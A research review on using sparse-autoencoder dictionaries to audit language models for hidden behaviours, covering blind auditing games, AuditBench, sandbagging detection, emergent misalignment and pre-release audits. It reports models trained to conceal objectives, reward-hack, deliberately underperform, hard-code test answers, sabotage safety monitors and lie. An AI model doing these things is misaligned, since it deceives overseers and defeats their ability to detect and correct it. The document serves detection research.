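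This protection depends on who prepares the dictionary. Suppose the organisers have planted a habit of recommending a brand of ladle and give the investigators a dictionary trained partly on cookery chats. The investigators will notice an unusual number of latents about soup and may sensibly start there. They haven't been told about the habit, but the organisers have given them a hint through their choice of text.

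### The hidden-objectives audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and colleagues, reports the best-known blind audit. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even through behavior users would not want. They first trained it on synthetic documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal its objective.

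*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams' methods included dictionaries, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

Comparing the winners with the losers therefore can't show how much the dictionary contributed. Searching the training data worked well here because the synthetic documents described the flaws in plain English, so anyone who thought of searching for "reward model" would have found them. A latent about reward models would have helped mainly by suggesting the search term.

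The dictionary's training text matters just as much, and later accounts of the audit, including the one in *AuditBench*, do not describe it. If that text included the synthetic documents, a latent for flawed reward models could have come from the documents alone, as with the invented poison vantrel. If it was ordinary text, the same latent would be evidence in favour of general dictionaries. Either way, the audit did not compare two dictionaries trained on different data, so it can't show whether targeted data would have helped.

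*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, an unreviewed study by the independent researcher Hoffend, examines a public replica of the model. Hoffend started with 43 latents that were more active when the replica concealed its objective than when it confessed, across 3,573 pairs of replies. He then followed four of them through the replica's three stages of training. Two latents for deflecting questions showed almost no difference between concealing and confessing replies until the last stage, when the replica was trained to resist interrogation.

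If this holds up, an auditor who looked for deflection latents in a model with a hidden goal but no training in hiding it would find nothing. But Hoffend started with replies already labelled as concealing or confessing, so his search was not blind. He also averaged the activations over each reply before running the dictionary, which is not how dictionaries are normally used, and he didn't test whether the latents affect behaviour. One of the two deflection latents responds to boilerplate self-descriptions, so it may track a stock phrase from the last stage of training rather than concealment.

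### AuditBench

A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time, and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to investigate. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

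The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, in one of two ways, which gave four models per behaviour.

The agent ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

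| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
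| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dictionary gave little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. The five tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, those trained on synthetic documents and with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these five tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

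This result may understate how useful dictionaries are in audits, because the agent could not run the dictionary on conversations of its choice. It received a fixed report showing the most active latents at each token of 50 general prompts, after another model had removed the latents for syntax and the tokens whose latents had no common theme. Such a report might not show a behaviour that appears only with certain users, such as giving nothing but praise to Anthropic researchers. A human auditor would probably try the dictionary on many conversations and compare the results.

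This can't be the whole explanation, however, because activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, worked from the same 50 prompts and were among the more useful internal tools.

The dictionary helped the agent audit a model that expresses scepticism of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The report contained latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two helper-model tools.

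If the dictionary had no effect on this model, a jump from 1 to 8 would have a probability of about 1 in 130. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56 models, and among that many, chance alone could produce at least one jump this unlikely up to a third of the time. The agent's transcript is better evidence because it shows the agent following the latents to the right subject.

The researchers had also used this model, along with eleven others, to develop their tools, which included choosing how strictly to filter the latents. Because they chose a single setting for all twelve models, it can't have been fitted closely to this one. Still, the dictionary's most impressive result comes from a model whose behaviour the tool's designers knew.

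Sometimes the dictionary gave the agent a useful clue that it didn't follow up. One model hard-codes the expected answers when it can't solve a programming problem, and presents the result as a complete solution. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coded answers.

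It is unclear whether a targeted dictionary would have changed this. A latent labelled "fake solution that passes the tests" would have been a much better hint than one about input formats, and training the dictionary on text full of such solutions might produce it. But an investigator would first have to suspect cheating on tests, and could then check for it by giving the model an impossible problem, without using a dictionary.

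### What the public dictionary was trained on

Sheshadri and colleagues used a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire trained it on layer 50 of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat data from the refusal study. It is therefore a general dictionary that was not trained on text about the 14 behaviours or on activations from the altered models.

According to the model card, Goodfire also removed toxic latents before release. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) put the share of latents removed at about 3.5%, including latents that never fired. The share was about 30% for Goodfire's Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which McGrath and colleagues trace to parts of the chat data.

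So training on ordinary chat was enough to produce latents for violent crime. But an auditor who downloads the dictionary and finds no latent for some crime can't tell whether the model lacks the concept, the dictionary missed it, or Goodfire deleted the latent. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the deleted latents.

The deletions probably had little effect on *AuditBench*, where the hidden behaviours are traits such as flattery and excessive enthusiasm. They would matter more in an audit that tests whether a model helps with violent crime. In that case, an auditor might train a targeted dictionary to recover concepts that the general dictionary had already found.

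### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could catch models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

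The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and apply linear probes for deception. It judged one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than guessing would get on average.

The blue team did not use dictionaries, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. This obstacle is greater for targeted dictionaries, since no one can download one for a danger that has not yet been identified.

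After the game, when they knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's dictionary on the two sandbagging models, code-named Cedar and Oak. Goodfire had built the dictionary for the Llama model from which both were derived. In Cedar and Oak, some of the latents most active during the tests had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama model, more of the most active latents were for mathematical and logical reasoning.

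One seemingly useful latent, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active when Cedar took tests than in ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active latents, so a blind auditor who started with those would have missed it, and its activation corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar underperformed. The researchers also had to adjust for a lower level of activity in ordinary chat before the latent appeared more active in Cedar than in the same model with the password. The blue team could not have made that comparison, because it had neither the password nor the original model.

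The original Llama model is a useful control. During the tests, its most active latent had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, but the model refused nothing. An auditor who saw this latent in a suspect model could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether dictionaries would have helped the blue team. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, because they used a dictionary only on the two guilty models, already knew those models were guilty, and did not steer with any of the latents. Sandbagging may also be a hard case for any dictionary. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, so it may have learned to give worse answers without representing them as deliberate failures. If so, including deceptive dialogues in the dictionary's training data would not help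 it find a concept of deliberate failure, because Cedar would not be using one.

The method that worked best used no dictionary. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test restored its full performance on that test. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it.

### An unexpected persona

A general dictionary has had one notable success, which involved emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The training data doesn't explain why learning to give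 bad advice about cars would have this effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* took the thousand or so latents whose activations fine-tuning had raised most on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. It then steered the original model with each latent and kept the ten that made the model misbehave most without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

The latent with the strongest effect fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play such a character. The researchers call it the toxic persona latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several other latents concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirically bad advice.

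This suggests that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthened its imitation of a villain, a plausible source of such advice. The model would then also show a villain's other behaviors. Reasoning models that OpenAI trained to give bad answers provide some independent support, because they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

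The dictionary that led to this explanation was trained on 136 billion tokens from pretraining documents, with no targeted data. The investigators didn't add examples of villains or sarcasm, so the explanation can't be a product of such additions.

The dictionary probably didn't need safety-relevant training data to have a latent for unpleasant characters. By the frequency estimate from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of this size has an even chance of covering a concept that appears once in about two million tokens, if all its latents are in use. Unpleasant characters are surely far more common than that in fiction, journalism and internet arguments. The surprise was that a familiar concept was driving the bad behaviour. The same dictionary might well have lacked a latent for a rare concept, such as a way of modifying pathogens.

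The audit was also easier than a blind one, as the researchers acknowledge, because they knew that the models misbehaved, had prompts that showed it, and could compare each model with its original. To see how much depended on the prompts, they ranked the latents again by their change on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic persona latents were still among the top hundred, so an auditor who read a hundred labels would have come across them. But the researchers don't know how well an auditor could test which of the hundred matter without already having a behaviour to measure.

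The toxic persona latent could also serve as a warning. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. However, the latent showed little activity in some models that gave harmful and rather incoherent replies after fine-tuning on human-written answers, so it would not warn of every problem.

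### Audits before release

Developers also audit models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. These audits matter most in practice, but they are harder to learn from because there is no known answer to check the findings against.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes such an audit, in which researchers used dictionaries to look for latents whose activity on prompts that test for misbehaviour had increased during the model's later training. Some of the latents with the largest increases related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

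This procedure can turn up unlisted concepts because nobody has to name them first. What it finds still depends on the prompts, and awareness of being tested is more likely to show up on tests than anywhere else. The finding also doesn't show that a dictionary needs safety data, because ordinary text contains plenty about fakes, hoaxes and scams. Outsiders would need to know the training mix as well as the labels to judge whether targeted data contributed to findings like this.

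Much of the auditing before release examines models' behaviour instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, developed for the audit of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit on five models in a blind game. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, who had two hours to read the reports, identified all five models correctly. The set-up the paper describes includes no dictionary.

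The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human found evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores. This resembles the case of the programming latents in *AuditBench*, where the evidence was available but the agent failed to draw the conclusion. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the result provides little evidence about detecting concealed goals, the case in which an auditor would most want to look inside a model.

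Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change model behaviour that nobody had planted. Agents with tools that read activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### The missing comparison

None of these audits compared a targeted dictionary with a general one on the same model, and no published blind audit appears to have done so. The table lists what is known about the dictionaries in the main cases.

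| Audit | Were the investigators blind? | Dictionary's training text | Result for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | Yes | Not described in later accounts | One of several methods used by the winning teams |
| *AuditBench* | Yes, though the tools' designers knew some answers | Ordinary chat | Little benefit overall, clear help in one highlighted case |
| Sandbagging, after the game | No | Ordinary chat | Suggestive latents, researchers divided |
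| Emergent misalignment | No, the behaviour was known | Pretraining documents | Suggested an explanation that steering supported |

Without the comparison, the weak result in *AuditBench* can't count against targeted data, because nobody tried any. It does suggest a limit on how much targeted data could add. For a dictionary to lead an agent to a hidden behaviour, it must have a readable latent for something relevant, the latent must appear in what the agent reads, and the agent must turn it into the right guess. If these have probabilities $c$, $s$ and $h$, each given that the previous step succeeded, the chance of success by this route is

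$$P = c \cdot s \cdot h$$

Targeted data mainly raises $c$, the dictionary's coverage of the behaviour. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the chance is 9%, and perfect coverage would raise it only to 15%. Doubling $h$ instead, with an agent that makes better use of what it reads, would raise it to 18%. The programming example failed at least partly at the last step. No one has measured how often each step fails, so either remedy could turn out to help more.

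The success with personas shows that a large general dictionary can reveal the cause of a surprising behaviour when that cause is a common concept, but it does not show that general dictionaries are good enough. For rare concepts, the best evidence is still Anthropic's bioweapons experiment, in which the investigators knew exactly what they were looking for.

The comparison would not be difficult to run. Researchers could train two dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B with the same settings and number of tokens, adding safety text to only one, and give each to the *AuditBench* agent. They would need to choose the safety text before seeing the list of behaviours, which should include some that the text doesn't cover. If the targeted dictionary helped only with the topics in its added text, it would be better for detecting dangers that auditors already suspect. If it also helped with the other behaviours,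 or at least did no worse on them than the dictionary without safety text, auditors would have a reason to use it when they don't know what to suspect.

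## How investigators' expectations enter an audit, and the controls for it

Training a general dictionary keeps investigators' expectations out of the choice of training data, but not out of the rest of the audit. Investigators still choose the text on which they inspect the latents, the contrast they use to rank them, and the topics a language model looks for when it flags suspicious latents.

### Four points of entry

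Suppose an auditor suspects that somebody trained a cooking assistant to promote one brand of ladle. In this invented case, the suspicion could shape the audit in four ways:

- The auditor adds thousands of conversations about soup to the dictionary's training data. The dictionary then forms latents about soup, whether or not the assistant promotes anything.
- The auditor works out what each latent means from cookery chats alone. If ladles are the only branded goods in those chats, a latent for brand names in general will look like a ladle latent.
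- The auditor ranks latents by how much more they fire on soup recipes than on cake recipes. Latents for salt and boiling water come out near the top.
- The auditor asks a language model to flag latents connected with ladles, kitchenware or advertising. It passes over a latent for telling customers that raw chicken is safe.

An auditor who uses a general dictionary avoids the extra soup latents but can still make all the other mistakes. The GPT-4o study that found the toxic persona latent is a real example. Its dictionary was general, but the researchers ranked the latents on prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour.

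A topic list can contain a lot of prior knowledge. In the sleeper-agent study, Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to summarise what a latent's text fragments had in common, and then to flag the fragments if they related to certain topics. The topics fitted the planted behaviours closely because the researchers knew what each model did.

Even a well-chosen list of topics can miss things. In the full-size coding model, Claude did not flag a latent that fired on code for enabling a debugging mode, though the researchers thought it looked suspicious. An auditor could rely less on the list by reading the summaries first, since Claude could write those without being given any topics.

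Some of these mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Writing a new topic list or reading the latents on different text takes little computation. But the auditor has to retrain the dictionary if it has no latent for a concept.

### What a find is worth

The effect of targeted training data on the evidence is easiest to see in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Take the claim that a model uses a certain concept in the behaviour under suspicion. Searching the dictionary for a latent for that concept changes the odds as follows:

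$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{concept used})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{concept not used})}$$

The probabilities in this table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| Dictionary | Chance of a latent if the concept is used | Chance if it is not | Odds multiplied by, if found | Odds multiplied by, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
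| General | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Targeted | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

With the general dictionary, finding the latent multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.01, or 10, and failing to find it multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. With the targeted dictionary, finding the latent multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and failing to find it multiplies them by 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Targeting therefore makes finding the latent weaker evidence and failing to find it stronger evidence.

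If the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, finding the latent raises it to 53% with the general dictionary but only to 14% with the targeted one. Not finding the latent lowers it to 9% with the general dictionary and to 3% with the targeted one.

However, the general dictionary would rarely produce such an impressive find. With these numbers, it contains the latent in only about 2% of cases, so the auditor learns little from nearly every search. The absence of the latent from a targeted dictionary can give some reassurance, provided that the added text makes the model represent the concept and the dictionary reads the right layer.

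An investigator who used both dictionaries would most often find a latent only in the targeted one. If the two results are independent, that outcome multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 0.91, or about 1.4, which is hardly worth reporting. They are probably not independent, because a concept the model represents strongly is more likely to have a latent in both.

A find is weak evidence mainly because it has a probability of 0.60 even when the model does not use the concept. This probability is high because any capable model can represent the topics an auditor is likely to add, whether or not it uses them to misbehave. Further tests can strengthen the evidence. Suppose that two thirds of the true finds also pass a steering test, but only a tenth of the false ones do. The probability of a find that passes is then 0.60 if the concept is used and 0.06 if it is not, so such a find multiplies the odds by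 10. A find in the general dictionary is equally strong evidence, but it is only one sixth as likely to occur when the suspicion is correct.

### Latents from models that have learned nothing

A dictionary can produce readable latents even for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the activations of Pythia research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers. They used 100 million tokens of ordinary text in both cases.

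A language model labelled 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the labels to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only one version scored near chance, a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared.

That control helps explain the result. In an ordinary random network, the word "anthrax" still starts from the same vector every time. A dictionary can therefore learn a latent for the word, and the label "anthrax" will be accurate even though the network can't complete a sentence. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve or perhaps strengthen. If an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sum of a few directions.

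A latent that fires on one word from the added text is very weak evidence about what the model learned. This fits the control run for the sleeper agents, where most of the suspicious-looking latents fired on single tokens.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that dictionaries only reflect their data. They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

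$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top activating examples. A latent that fires only on "HATE" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed low. An auditor could use this as a quick filter, although a high value proves little, because the control with meaningless vectors also had high entropy.

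Other results are more favourable to dictionaries. *Towards Monosemanticity* found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and in Heap and colleagues' own tests the gap was wider for small models. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' explanation is that rare words tend to correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare. If they are right, auditors should worry most about topics with their own vocabulary. A latent for "pathogen" could easily come from the text alone, but a latent for concealing a mistake is less likely to, because that concept has no typical word.

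*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects these results to a wider pattern. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar finding for a version of the language model BERT with random weights, whose activations predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

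The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism in question, such as a model with random weights, a model with a single random block, or a checkpoint from early in training. For an audit, a random network is a weak control. A competent model that lacks only the suspected behaviour is a stricter one.

### Partly random dictionaries and the model's own text

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made the dictionary partly random instead. In their most successful version, every latent started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it throughout training. These dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones, with an interpretability score of 0.87 compared with 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5.

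They did equally well (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal editing test, which measures whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris. This is troubling because causal tests are supposed to detect latents that only describe the text.

However, the restriction is looser than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept. Turning it as far as the rule allows can raise its similarity to that concept to 0.6, about what Plascencia found for normal dictionaries on artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test also involves learning which latents to change, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some combination may work even if no single latent is meaningful. Predicting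 what one latent will do and then steering with it leaves much less room for luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on dictionaries.

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to unfamiliar training text. The researchers had each model write about 100 million tokens from an empty prompt and trained dictionaries on the result, so that neither the investigators nor the web supplied any text. To measure stability, they trained each dictionary twice from different random starts and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run. For the base model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents had a close match when the dictionaries were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on collections of instructions and answers, which the model had not been trained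 to handle.

Training on the model's own text usually gave slightly less stable latents than training on ordinary web text, but it reduced what Cho and colleagues call fake features in five of seven models. These are latents that fire more than 10% of the time on random sequences of tokens. However, this definition misses the latents that should worry an auditor most. A latent for the invented poison vantrel, for example, would not fire on random tokens and so would pass as genuine.

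Training the dictionary on text the model generates would keep the auditor's expectations out of the training data. But rare concepts would still be rare in that data, and a sleeper agent that never receives its trigger would generate no text about its hidden behaviour.

### Contrasts that select cues

Ranking latents by how differently they fire on two sets of text has a weakness that has nothing to do with the dictionary's training data. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They describe the activations on a passage of reasoning as

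$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that stands for everything that varies between passages. The vector $g$ has an average squared length of 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions.

With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, a dictionary does not represent anything weaker than $\lambda/2$ in a single direction. Suppose $\lambda = 5$, as in the earlier calculations, the cue has strength 5, and the varying part has strength 10 spread over 100 directions. The varying part typically has a strength of only 1 in each direction, far below the threshold of 2.5, so the dictionary represents the cue but almost none of the varying part. A contrast between reasoning and other text then ranks the cue's latent first, even though reasoning was present in the activations.

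The same could happen with deception, which can take many forms. If the liars in a set of deceptive dialogues often say "to be perfectly honest", comparing those dialogues with honest ones may select a latent for that phrase. Adding more dialogues of the same kind would not help, because the liars in them would often use the phrase too.

Ma and colleagues treat the calculation as motivation for their experiments, because it describes an idealised dictionary. Their experiments support the same conclusion. After finding that many supposed reasoning latents fire when a few words are inserted, they asked a language model to find counterexamples for the rest. The model wrote text that activated these latents but contained no reasoning, and it reworded passages of reasoning so that the latents no longer fired. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they found no latent that met their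 criteria for a genuine reasoning latent.

Requiring a latent to respond the same way after any rewording that keeps the meaning is a strict standard. A latent for one kind of reasoning could fail it and still be useful, but an auditor who intends to report that a model "represents deception" needs a standard close to this one.

### Labels that mislead

A latent's label can be wrong even if the latent is good. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and their labels. One latent had a label about instructions for web development, but text written to fit the label did not activate it, and it responded instead to the programming language Dart. Another was labeled as representing third-person singular verbs, but it fired on "Hates" in film titles.

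An auditor looking for hostility would ignore the second latent under its old label and might flag it under the correct one, even though a film title is not a safety concern. These cases were chosen to showcase a new labelling method, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. Anyone can repeat the underlying test by writing new text that fits a label and checking whether the latent fires on it.

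Some of these errors may have a systematic cause. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* finds through theoretical analysis that existing explanation methods have a frequency bias, which makes them emphasise patterns of wording over meaning. This bias could be especially harmful with jailbreaks, because many reuse the same opening phrases. To correct it, the paper proposes choosing the words of each explanation from a fixed vocabulary. *SAGE* (2025) adds that labels written in a single pass are often untested and fail to account for latents with several unrelated triggers. Its method generates several explanations and revises them after testing them on new text.

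Researchers can also interpret a latent without collecting examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that writes a label directly from the latent's direction. For a latent that Neuronpedia labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", the model wrote "lively atmosphere". The latent fired on the word "lively" in passages about debates and music as well as places. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) interprets latents from the weights of the model and the dictionary, and checks the result by removing latents. Both methods avoid bias from the inspection text, but not from the dictionary's training data, because that data determined the latent's direction.

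For safety, the most relevant test is of latents labeled as related to deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put each model into a party game at the moment when the other players demand to know which side it is on. A model playing the secret leader could tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once.

The researchers then examined latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries while a model lied. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most cases. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dictionary. They tested more than 100 latents related to deception, and turning them down or up did not stop the lying, but turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from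 mentioning them.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran some models only twice. Lying in the game is also unusual, because a player who bluffs is following the rules, and the model may represent the bluff as good play. Still, the result fits what we know about labels. A latent labeled from stories about betrayal may respond to betrayal as a subject, which is absent when a player calmly claims to be on the winning side.

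In a second experiment, which used 149 prompts about insider trading, the latents as a whole clearly separated replies in which the model made the illegal trade from refusals. DeLeeuw and colleagues see this as a promising way to assess risk without labels. But the latents that differed most included ones for quantity fields and code for executing trades, so the separation may only reflect that the model was placing an order.

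### Is a missing latent also a bias?

Supporters of targeted data can reply that a general dictionary is not neutral either. Its latents depend on how often topics appear in web text, and nobody chose those frequencies with safety in mind. If an auditor finds no latent for a danger, the reason may be that the web text covers it too little.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared dictionaries for the small model GPT-2 by counting latents with similar directions. Two dictionaries trained on different broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama, shared only 29% of their latents. Dictionaries trained on RedPajama and on a set of simple children's stories shared 6%. Two dictionaries of the same size trained on the same text from different random starts shared about 55%, so the random start explains only part of the difference. Two auditors who both use a general dictionary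 could therefore have mostly different latents to search.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data also supports the case for training on safety-relevant data. They generated activations from 3,200 known concepts, some of them thousands of times more frequent than others, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, one for each concept. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. A wider general dictionary may therefore be a poor substitute for changing the training data.

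Critics answer that anyone who can collect text about a danger already knows the concept, and can build a linear probe for much less than it costs to train a dictionary. They would reserve dictionaries for finding unknown concepts, the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out using dictionaries for known concepts, and they cite encouraging results, particularly when cost matters. The cost advantage presumably depends on already having a trained dictionary. If an auditor must train a new one for each suspicion, cost favours the probe.

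Peng and colleagues' own examples suggest that narrow data can contain concepts its users had not thought of, which gives the supporters a possible answer. In one study, researchers trained a dictionary on the subject matter they wanted to examine, such as news headlines, and used it to find out what made people click. Nobody listed the possible reasons beforehand, yet the dictionary produced better hypotheses than several other methods. Dictionaries trained on congressional speeches had latents for postal reform and for people called Katie or Kathryn.

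But those researchers were studying the text, so a latent that reflected a pattern in the headlines was a success. An auditor studying a model would have to count the same result as a possible error. Peng and colleagues' other main example does concern a model. Just after the model wrote the first line of a couplet, which ended in "it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, and the model later ended the second line with that word. The researchers confirmed by intervention that the model was planning its rhyme.

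Whether a probe or a targeted dictionary is the better tool therefore depends on how much the auditor already knows. The critics are right that a probe is better for a question such as "is this prompt about nerve agents?" For a question such as "what affects whether the model helps with chemistry?", the auditor knows the topic but not the answer. A targeted dictionary can suggest candidate answers, as long as the auditor has a way to tell which of them come from the model.

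### A checklist for an audit

Six controls cover most of the errors described so far. The last column lists studies that used the control or something close to it.

| Control | Error it catches | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| A general dictionary beside the targeted one | Crediting the added data with a concept that the general dictionary already had | Kissane and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, Shi and colleagues |
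| A control model on the same data | Taking latents that come from the data for signs of the suspected behaviour | Bricken and colleagues |
| Matched harmless data | Taking differences in style, format or subject for harm | Weng and colleagues, Smith and colleagues |
| A planted concept left out of the targeted data | Overlooking whatever nobody listed | Kassem and colleagues, in part |
| Labels written on neutral text | Giving a broad latent a narrow, alarming label | Weng and colleagues |
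| Steering | Reporting latents that mark text but do not affect behaviour | Bricken and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues |

The general dictionary should have the same width and number of training tokens as the targeted one, and ideally each should be trained from several random seeds. Otherwise, a latent that appears only in the targeted dictionary may be there by chance. At the rates measured for GPT-2, nearly half of the latents would lack a counterpart even if both dictionaries were trained on the same text.

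Investigators use the control model to estimate the chance of finding the latent when the model doesn't use the concept (0.60 in the odds example). The fairest control is probably the original model fine-tuned on harmless conversations of the same length and format.

Matched harmless data is useful in the dictionary's training text and in the contrast that ranks the latents. Weng and colleagues used it in the contrast. The match for a deceptive dialogue could be the same conversation with one fact changed. For example, an assistant could claim in both versions that it checked every row of a spreadsheet, but have opened the file in only one. A latent for confident claims would then fire equally on both.

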